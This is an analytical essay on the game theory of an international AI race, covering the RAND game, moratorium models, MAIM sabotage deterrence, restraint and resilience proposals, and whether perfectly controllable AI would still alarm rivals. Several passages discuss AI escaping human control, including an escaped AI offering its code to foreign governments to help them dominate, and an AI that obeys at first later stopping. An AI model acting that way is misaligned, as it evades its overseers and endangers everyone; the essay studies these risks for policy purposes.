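In the RAND game, how far the danger restrains a country depends on what it expects its rival to do. Accelerating always gains the country 3, but it loses c only if the rival would have held back. If the country thinks the rival will hold back with probability q, restraint is better when q is above 3/c. When c is 4, the country must be more than 75% sure that its rival will hold back. When c is 30, it needs to be only more than 10% sure. If it is certain that the rival will race, accelerating is better however large c is.

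Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, analyses that last situation, in which two states are already racing and each assumes that if it does not deploy AGI, the other will. If the AI escapes control, both states suffer the same catastrophe, whoever deployed it, so this danger does not affect a state's choice between leading and following.

Suppose deployment costs 1, the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, and the follower gets nothing. A state would rather lead than follow if the prize is worth more than 1.25. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 for each state, deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 26.25. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a state that waits keeps the peace, so the prospect of a more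 destructive war is a stronger deterrent.

If Tan is right, states have no restraint for perfect control to remove. But his payoffs leave room for restraint earlier in the race. With a prize of 10 in this example, a state that deploys has an expected payoff of −13, while both states get 0 if neither deploys, so a state that was sure its rival would wait would wait too. Abraham and colleagues describe governments deciding whether to start racing, while Tan describes the last moments of a race, when governments no longer believe each other. He expects monitoring to calm both states while AGI is distant, but to set off a sprint once one of them gets close.

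*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a forum post by a philosophy teacher, calculates the chance of disaster above which a state should stop racing if its rival has stopped. This chance is 10% if disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, and 1% if it would be 99 times as bad. The threshold does not depend on how bad losing would be, because a rival that has stopped cannot win. The post argues that most heads of Western AI laboratories take the danger seriously enough for an agreement to make sense.

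*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a bleaker conclusion by assuming that governments value relative power above absolute safety. In its account, governments see defeat by a rival as an immediate threat and loss of control of AI as a future one, so each cuts safety to the minimum. The two works disagree more about how officials weigh a national defeat against a disaster for everyone than about game theory.

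Fear of losing control can also make a state race harder. If a government thinks its own AI would have a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's only 80%, and it would lose 100 units of value in a catastrophe, deploying first is worth an extra 10. Tan calls this the saviour premium, and he finds the reasoning behind it in public statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. If every developer could fully control its AI, this reason to race would disappear, along with a reason to hold back.

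### Leaders and laggards

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a state would impose a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a ban.

In one model, a leader and a laggard each choose to pause or to race. A state that pauses can still win, more slowly but with no risk of losing control of its AI. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control. If the winner keeps control, it gets a payoff of 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states get −C, so when C is 2, that outcome is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

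Each state has two thresholds. It pauses alongside a rival that pauses if C is at least

(W/r)·(1 − e⁻ᵇ)·L − 1,

and it pauses even if its rival races if C is at least

((1 − r)W/r)·(eᵇ − 1)·L − 1.

Here r is the 15% risk, L is the state's chance of losing when both follow the same policy, and b is the speed advantage from racing. The same formulas apply to both states, but L is larger for the laggard, so the catastrophe has to be worse to make the laggard pause.

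Roussel and colleagues sort the outcomes into four "worlds". The examples below assume that the winner takes everything (W = 1) and that b is 1.5, its value in the model when uncertainty about how to build superintelligence is low.

| World | What the states do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Equal states, C below 1.6 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | Equal states, C between 1.6 and 8.9 |
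| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Equal states, C above 8.9 |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Leader with a 90% chance of winning, C between 1.0 and 3.7 |

In the Subversion world, the leader can be careful because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard will probably lose unless it cuts corners. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that whether a laggard takes such a risk depends on how hostile it is to the leader. In the paper's model, a laggard that is weak, or only moderately hostile, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

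Setting C to zero in the moratorium model does not represent perfect control, because a state that loses control would still forfeit the prize. That is why a leader with a 90% chance of winning would pause alongside the laggard even with C at zero. Setting the 15% risk to zero does not work either, because the model calculates the speed advantage b from that risk, so a race without risk would be no faster than a pause.

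Changing only the risk in the model, while keeping the speed advantage at 1.5, can answer the question. The next table shows the results for two equal states, with W still at 1.

| Chance of losing control in a race | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 5% | 6.8 | 32 |
| 1% | 38 | 171 |
| 0 | No value is enough | No value is enough |

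If control were perfect, both states would race, as in the RAND game. But they could stop holding back well before then. At a 1% risk of losing control, a state would pause alongside its rival only if it thought losing control was at least 38 times as bad as winning was good. Someone who expects loss of control to cause human extinction might think it is that bad, but an official who imagines an expensive accident would not.

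The 15% figure is a judgement that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers, which they acknowledge are very uncertain. In these surveys, between 38% and 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes such as a permanent loss of human control. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%.

They also argue that governments increasingly recognise the danger, citing the open letters and the international summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the AI safety institutes that followed. But a government that dismisses the danger, as President Trump has, behaves as if it already had perfect control over AI.

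### Why knowing more can be dangerous

An earlier paper, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), models teams that trade safety for speed. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, and its safety level is the probability that the AI works without disaster. The larger μ is, the more capability matters relative to cutting corners. The teams' enmity, e, runs from 0, when a team does not mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

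They found that teams can be safer when they know less about each other. With two teams, μ at 2 and enmity at 1, their formulas give these results:

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% |

A team that doesn't know how skilled any team is, including itself, expects skill to decide the race, and a small cut in safety would improve its chances too little to be worth the danger. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble. If every team's skill is known to all, a leader with a close rival cuts its safety just enough to stay ahead. A leader with an advantage of 0.3 would choose a safety level of 0.3, leaving a 70% chance of disaster.

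Reducing enmity lowers the chance of disaster. When teams know everyone's capability, the chance falls from 42% to 23% as enmity falls from 1 to 0.5. More competitors usually make the race more dangerous. When teams don't know anyone's capability and enmity is 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from zero to 60%.

Sarah Kreps suggests that governments should make the race more transparent, but transparency can have opposing effects. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that states compete less when they discover they are far apart, but may cut corners to win when they discover they are close. The paper also finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance gives a much better chance of victory.

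If the AI were certain to obey, the teams would need no precautions against disaster, so they would all drop them and the most capable team would win. Knowing about rivals would no longer cause accidents, but it could still encourage a preventive attack by a team that learned it was about to lose permanently.

### Do people respond to the risk at all?

All these theorists assume that players weigh the danger correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race by analysing the choices of 338 participants, who played in pairs. In each round, safe development moved a player forward one step, while unsafe development moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The more often a player chose unsafe development, the higher their chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of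 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Every game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

Participants often chose the unsafe option, and did so about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. Their attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. But the odds that a participant would choose the unsafe option were nearly twice as high if their opponent had just chosen it, other things being equal. Participants who were ahead tended to be more careful than those who were behind, though this difference was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

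If governments behave like this, perfect control would change their behaviour less than the models predict, because the size of the danger did not guide the players' choices. But the researchers had not planned to test the effect of the opponent's moves, and examined it only after their main predictions failed. The setback also harmed only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI that escaped control would harm the careful state as well. Governments also have advisers and months to think about the decision.

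### What could restrain a race without that danger?

Root models the race between the United States and China. In his simplest version, mutual cooperation would give the highest economic growth, but the two countries sabotage each other instead. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry worse. Shared risks can make cooperation possible in his model, and loss of control is only one of them. Perfect control would still leave the risks of misuse and proliferation, so it would weaken the case for cooperation but not necessarily eliminate it.

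States would have less reason to race if the gap between winning and losing were smaller. If the loser in the RAND game got 8 instead of 0, accelerating would gain a country only 0.6, and an expense of 1 would be enough to deter it. A state might expect a gap this small if it thought that its nuclear weapons would protect it, or that it could build its own AI a year later. Tan finds that if the follower received half the prize, neither state would have any reason to go first, however safe or dangerous the AI was. But the follower would have to believe that the winner would still share the prize after winning, which is another commitment problem.

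The assumption of a single finish line also matters. In a version of their game with many rounds, Abraham and colleagues let countries earn money from ordinary AI while they wait for AGI. Suppose control is perfect, and each country earns 1 a round if both hold back but only 0.8 if both race, because racing wastes money. A country that races first earns 1.2 that round, but its rival then races for the rest of the game. Holding back is worth more than racing first if AGI is ten rounds away on average (14 in total, against 12.9), but less if it is two rounds away on average (6, against 7.5).

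States could therefore restrain a race for a controllable AI while it still seemed distant, even if they didn't fear disaster. The forecasts of 2026 make this harder, because a government that expects AGI next year has little to lose from a rival's later punishment. Root's finding that repeated play worsens the rivalry is another reason for caution, because it shows that the benefit of repetition depends on the details of the game.

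Most of these models have only two players and treat each as a single decision-maker. But an agreement between Washington and Beijing would not bind a third country, and private companies do most AI development. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide their companies' choices. A government that saw no advantage in racing might still have to restrain companies that were racing each other for profit. Perfect control would remove one argument for restraining them, the risk of losing control of the AI.

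In the models, states also know the risks. In reality, nobody can eliminate the danger of losing control, but a government can believe that its engineers have done so. Suppose two equal states think losing control would be 20 times as bad as winning would be good. In the modified moratorium model, each will pause even if the other races if they know racing carries a 15% risk, but both will race if they wrongly believe the risk is 1%.

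## Would a controllable AI still alarm rivals, and what could prevent an attack?

A controllable AI would still alarm its owner's rivals, because the owner could use it against them. If engineers solved the control problem, nobody would have to fear an AI escaping, but Beijing and Washington would each still have to guess what the other meant to do with its AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) contains the best-known version of this argument. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI at the time. They argue that a rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival whether or not the rival keeps control of it. The AI could destroy everyone if it escaped, or give its owner complete power over everyone else if it obeyed. They expect a great power to act against such a project without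 waiting to find out whether the AI can be controlled.

### What each outcome would mean for the rival

Hendrycks and his co-authors think both dangers would probably come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human help. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does first-rate AI research, each working about 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year. They think a state that started a recursion at full speed would probably lose control of it, but that some states would be tempted because it might also be the quickest way to a monopoly on power.

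A rival has to judge the owner's intentions, but these matter only while the owner controls the AI. An owner that loses control is in as much danger as the rival. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that even the owner's allies would then have reason to be gravely concerned.

Suppose the owner gains 10 if the superintelligence obeys. The rival thinks there is an even chance that the owner would then use it to dominate them, in which case the rival would lose 40. If the AI escapes, each side loses 100. The table shows what each side can expect from the project.

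| Chance that the AI escapes | Owner | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | −28 |
| 1% | 8.9 | −20.8 |
| 0 | 10 | −20 |

When the AI has a 10% chance of escaping, both states gain if the owner stops. Perfect control reduces the rival's expected loss by less than a third, from 28 to 20, and gives the owner a good reason to continue. The rest of the rival's loss depends on how much it trusts the owner. If the rival put the chance of domination at 5% instead of 50%, its expected loss would fall from 20 to 2.

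The two states also need to agree on the size of the risk. If the owner puts the risk at 1% and the rival puts it at 10%, the owner expects to gain 8.9 and carries on, while the rival expects to lose 28. Xi and Trump already seem to disagree about the risk.

A government might also knowingly accept a large risk. In this example, the owner would go ahead at any risk below about 9%. Before the first atomic test, some scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials in an AI race would tolerate a risk of more than 10% if the alternative was falling behind.

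Even an AI that had already escaped might not unite the two states. Rendall and colleagues report a suggestion that such an AI could send its code to foreign governments with little to lose and offer to help them dominate the world. A government that accepted might think it had gained a controllable AI.

### Defeat, war and loss of control

Rendall and colleagues divide the dangers of an AI race into three: a rival may win, the race may cause a war, and humanity may lose control of AI. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races, but loss of control is new. A state with a decisive advantage could make itself the ruler of an international system that now has none, or an AI that escaped human control might take that position instead.

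Perfect control would remove only the danger of humans losing control of the AI. One side could still win and dominate the other, and the losing side could still start a war to prevent it. Control might even make war more likely if it convinced the losing side that its rival's AI would work.

But they have doubts about preventive war. Officials have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. Both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either attacking the other over an activity that looks harmless. Still, they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a state might take that risk again if it could see that its rival's AI was going through an intelligence explosion.

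A government that thinks superintelligence is a fantasy won't bomb a data centre to prevent it, but it also won't make its own companies be careful.

### An obedient AI and its owner's own citizens

Saying that a state controls its AI doesn't specify who within the state controls it. A ruler who wants to rig an election or fire on a crowd needs many people to go along, and some may refuse, but an AI that always obeys would not. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance might support an "unshakable totalitarian regime".

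Leopold Aschenbrenner also feared lasting totalitarian rule, which was one of his reasons for wanting the United States to win. Rendall and colleagues call the fear reasonable but point out that an American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home. They expect leaders to ask for AI that serves their own interests before humanity's.

A foreign government may take some comfort from knowing that Congress, the courts and the voters can restrain an American president. If the president controlled an AI that made those institutions powerless, that government would have only the president's word to rely on.

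Hendrycks and colleagues suggest one way to spread power more widely, though they propose it more as a response to automation than to dictatorship. A state could give every citizen a digital key to a share of the country's computing power, which only that citizen could use or rent out. Citizens could then withhold their share, as workers can now withhold their labour. This would work only if the government couldn't seize the computers or cancel the keys, and a government with a superintelligence probably could.

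### Could AI help states keep their promises?

AI might also make a peaceful agreement easier. A human inspector who sees enough to confirm that a factory is harmless may also learn its secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI could examine the code and commands at a data centre and report only whether the owner was keeping to the agreement. They call the idea speculative but increasingly plausible.

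Rendall and colleagues report a more ambitious hope, that AGI might let countries make binding commitments. This would solve the commitment problem in the earlier worked example, where the declining state attacked because nothing could make its rival keep to a lasting division of the prize.

It is not obvious what could hold two governments to an agreement that would prevent an attack. An AI that its owner fully controls can't bind the owner, who can tell it to stop. The AI would have to obey the agreement and refuse later orders from either government. Each government would also have to be sure that the other had not secretly tampered with it. The governments would therefore need to solve the problem of controlling AI and be willing to give up some of that control.

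Binding commitments could also make threats more dangerous. A state might commit itself to attacking unless its rival gave way, and then be unable to back down. Rendall and colleagues therefore expect AGI to help with coercion as well as cooperation.

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) raises another difficulty, which is that AI inspectors do not exist yet and may not exist until development has passed the critical thresholds. Later, Rendall and colleagues expect, better algorithms will make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware, so inspecting the largest data centres would no longer be enough. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI inspectors could still help then, presumably because they would be cheap enough to send to many small sites.

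### Deterrence by sabotage

Until such inspections are possible, Hendrycks and colleagues think states can deter each other by threatening sabotage. They argue that their proposal, MAIM, already describes the situation, because large AI projects are easy to spy on and disrupt.

A state worried about a rival's project would begin with espionage. If that was not enough, it could move to covert sabotage and then to open cyberattacks. It could next physically attack data centres or their power plants, though Hendrycks and his co-authors think this would probably be unnecessary. The last resort would be wider hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the rival a chance to back down before the next.

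The rival could try to put its data centres underground. By one estimate, this would make construction take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Spies and saboteurs could still get in, especially while the site was being built.

To maintain MAIM, governments would have to explain in advance which actions they might take and why, so that nobody mistook a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They would also have to build data centres far from cities, open them to inspection and agree not to fortify them. The model for that agreement is the 1972 treaty, later threatened by SDI, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences.

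The standoff is supposed to be temporary. While it lasted, countries would grow rich from ordinary AI and might come to trust each other more. They could then agree how to share the benefits of superintelligence and develop it slowly under joint supervision.

### Would anyone know when to act?

A red line is the point that triggers a threatened response. Hendrycks has proposed drawing it at an intelligence recursion, when thousands of AIs are doing AI research without people. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this would be too late, because a recursion might produce a decisive advantage before a rival could notice and respond. He also shares Delaney's concern that a state could advance in steps too small to provoke a response. And an AI needs much the same skills for ordinary programming as for AI research.

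METR found that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, but that people still directed the work. A foreign intelligence service watching the company would struggle to tell how close it was to recursive self-improvement.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. Like Delaney, they think ambiguity can deter. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no country has tested how destructive it would have to be. This is a fair point about ambiguity, but people would notice a cyberattack that shut down the power grid, while a rival's progress in AI research may have no visible effect.

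Arnold argues in his article that analysts would rely too much on counting chips and data centres, and could miss a better algorithm, as they did with DeepSeek's cheaply trained model. They could also wrongly conclude that a country stockpiling chips for a national cloud service was rushing to build superintelligence.

Having many separate projects makes a false alarm more likely. By one count, at least a dozen American laboratories are developing leading models. Suppose Chinese intelligence has a 5% chance each year of mistaking ordinary work at any given one for a bid for dominance. If these mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year across twelve laboratories is about 46%.

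Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish something it cannot see. It would first have to threaten targets unrelated to dangerous AI, which looks more like blackmail.

### Would the threat prevent a war or cause one?

In a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned that MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, without knowing when the critical moment had come. Arnold describes how this could become self-reinforcing, because a state that thinks its rival is about to attack its AI project has a reason to attack the rival's project first.

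In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence because it relies on striking first, which nuclear deterrence made pointless. A state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked might also be able to block an attack, so the threat of one gives states a reason to hurry.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information and sudden breakthroughs could cause conflict, but say that any race to superintelligence has these problems. They think MAIM makes the outcome less chaotic by getting states to discuss their limits and start with mild measures. They also say that critics hold MAIM to the wrong standard. Wildeford and Delaney had objected in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that retaliation would be less reliable than under nuclear deterrence and that the victim might not know who was responsible.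 Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM works by disrupting a project before it succeeds, so it doesn't depend on retaliation or on the victim knowing who attacked. But a victim that doesn't know who sabotaged its project, or whether anyone did, won't learn what it must stop doing.

They compared MAIM with the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison was more promising in September 2025 than it is now, after a second round of strikes. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

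The threat of sabotage may not deter a determined state. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argued that a state that gives up its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well try. This argument is too strong if a state can keep its ordinary AI by giving up only the race for dominance. Suppose ordinary AI is worth 4 and dominance is worth 10. If sabotage would destroy all the state's AI, it should race only if it has more than a 40% chance of avoiding sabotage. If sabotage would stop only the forbidden project and leave the state with ordinary AI worth 3, it should race if that chance is above about 14%.

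Limited sabotage is therefore safer for the attacker but deters less. Abecassis doubts that it could do more than delay a project, since developers can restore a saved copy of their model. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI, which slowed the work but never stopped it. A state could strengthen the threat by extending it to other targets, but this would again risk a wider war.

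Hendrycks and Khoja think a delay would still be useful. A state that insisted on racing would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research, and by refusing to negotiate, it would reveal its intentions to rivals. MIRI would rather set the red line much earlier, when a state manufactures advanced chips or gathers large numbers of them in one place, because other states could see these activities more easily. But this would delay many of the benefits of AI, including those that MAIM is designed to preserve.

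### Promising not to dominate

A state could also try to make its rivals less afraid. Patell and Guest explore how the United States might show restraint, meaning that it would not threaten its adversaries' survival even if it had an AI that made doing so easy. They argue that restraint would serve America's own interests by making war less likely. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

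America could not reassure China simply by making a sacrifice. Suppose a gesture sets America back 5 units of value, and avoiding a preventive war is worth 8. A government with no wish to dominate anyone would make the gesture, but one that planned to dominate China later, and expected to gain 50 by doing so, would have even more reason to make it. China would learn nothing from the gesture because both governments would make it. A penalty for domination would change the second government's plans only if it were larger than 50.

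The alternative is what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, which makes domination difficult or impossible. Some of the measures they discuss don't require a major technical advance. A company could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into its model specification, the document that sets out how its AI should behave. Special hardware could keep AI systems from having certain capabilities. The government could change who works with its most powerful AI, how it may use that AI, and who has the power to take the country to war.

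Of these, a rule in a model specification is the easiest to adopt and probably the least convincing. China could not easily tell whether the military used the same version as the public, and an owner with full control could rewrite the rule overnight. Legal limits on going to war are public and slower to change, but they work only if the president obeys the law. Hardware limits might outlast a change of president, and a rival could perhaps inspect them, but they would also have to withstand a superintelligence whose owner had told it to find a way around them.

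Patell and Guest also consider more speculative mechanisms, including escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable until both sides have kept their word. Escrow for AI would partly depend on technology that nobody has yet.

But partial reassurance may be enough to prevent an attack. In the earlier worked example, the declining state attacked only if it thought a decisive breakthrough was at least about 70% likely. Suppose China is 90% sure that America will get a decisive AI and assumes that America would use it against China. If restraint measures persuaded China that there was a 25% chance that America would not use the AI against it, China would put the danger at about 68% and would no longer attack.

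A temporary promise would be enough if China expected to catch up. But if AI keeps improving itself and the American lead keeps growing, China would have to trust every future American government.

### Surviving an attack instead of threatening one

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States prepare to withstand trouble on the way to AGI. In nuclear strategy, to ride out an attack is to absorb it and still be able to respond. They want to make the American AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI weapons. The strategy is not meant to win the race to AGI or to slow it down.

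Resilience can deter an attack by making it less useful. Suppose China gains 2 from each year that America's AI is delayed and loses 3 by attacking. An attack that caused a two-year delay would leave China better off, but not if America had enough spare capacity to recover in one year.

Under Mazarr's own proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, a country would hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI infrastructure, keep spares and defend the sites. It would also protect its power grid and train the public to cope with disruption. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of such attacks. Each would also need good intelligence on the other and would have to invest enough to avoid falling far behind.

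These plans conflict directly with MAIM. A state that follows Mazarr's advice and moves its computers into protected sites makes a first strike less tempting. But a rival government that believes in MAIM could see the same move as preparation for a bid to dominate the world, and Hendrycks and Khoja would treat it as evidence of hostile intentions if the state also refused to negotiate. The two countries would have to agree on what such preparations meant before either began them.

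Resilience at American data centres also does not reassure China about what America will do with the AI inside them. It could make China more afraid, because it takes away one way of stopping the project. China would feel safer only if it could withstand American AI weapons too. If Washington wanted the strategy to calm both sides, it would have to accept, and perhaps welcome, China developing its own countermeasures.

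Mazarr is less worried about this because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, through many small advances. No country would then suddenly be able to impose its will on another, and each would have time to adapt. Early in 2026 he expected the first of a long series of dangerous incidents within months, some of them caused by AI acting on its own. The break-in at Hugging Face in July fits that forecast. His expectation of slow progress looks less secure after METR's report, and countermeasures that take years to build would not help much against a breakthrough that takes months.

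Resilience is also useful in other ways, whichever country is ahead. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) compares AI competition to a marathon won by the country that gains most after subtracting the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption. On this view, a country that recovers well from accidents could beat one that reaches each new capability first.

### Which proposals would a controllable AI still require?

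| Proposal | If the AI might escape | If the AI always obeyed its owner |
|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Could deter projects that endanger everyone | Rivals would still have a motive, but the owner's allies might object |
| Restraint | Would not help, because the AI might ignore the promise | Still needed |
| Rideout | Could limit the damage from smaller accidents | Still needed |
| Joint safety research | Needed | No longer needed for control |

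MAIM would lose part of its justification if the AI were certain to obey its owner. A state that sabotages a project likely to kill everyone can claim to be protecting the world, including the project's owner. Without that danger, the saboteur would be protecting only itself and others who feared the owner. It would still have reason to act, but the owner would be much more likely to see the sabotage as aggression.

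Restraint would become more important if AI were controllable, because the owner's intentions would decide what happened to everyone else. Rideout would still be useful, since a controllable AI could help its owner attack and help terrorists build weapons. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes two separate problems that depend on each other: keeping meaningful human influence over AI, and keeping enough stability among rival states to make that influence possible. Solving the technical part of the first problem would not solve the second.

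Rendall and colleagues fear that apparent success in controlling AI would make governments complacent, just as decades without a nuclear war have made people behave as if deterrence will never fail. They add that an AI that obeys at first may later stop, particularly if it has to compete with powerful AIs that don't obey.

They would start with joint research on safety, which might succeed even if broader agreements fail. This research would make whoever deploys superintelligence first more likely to know how to control it. A government that shared its safety methods would protect itself from its rival's accidents, but it would also make its rival's AI a more dependable weapon.
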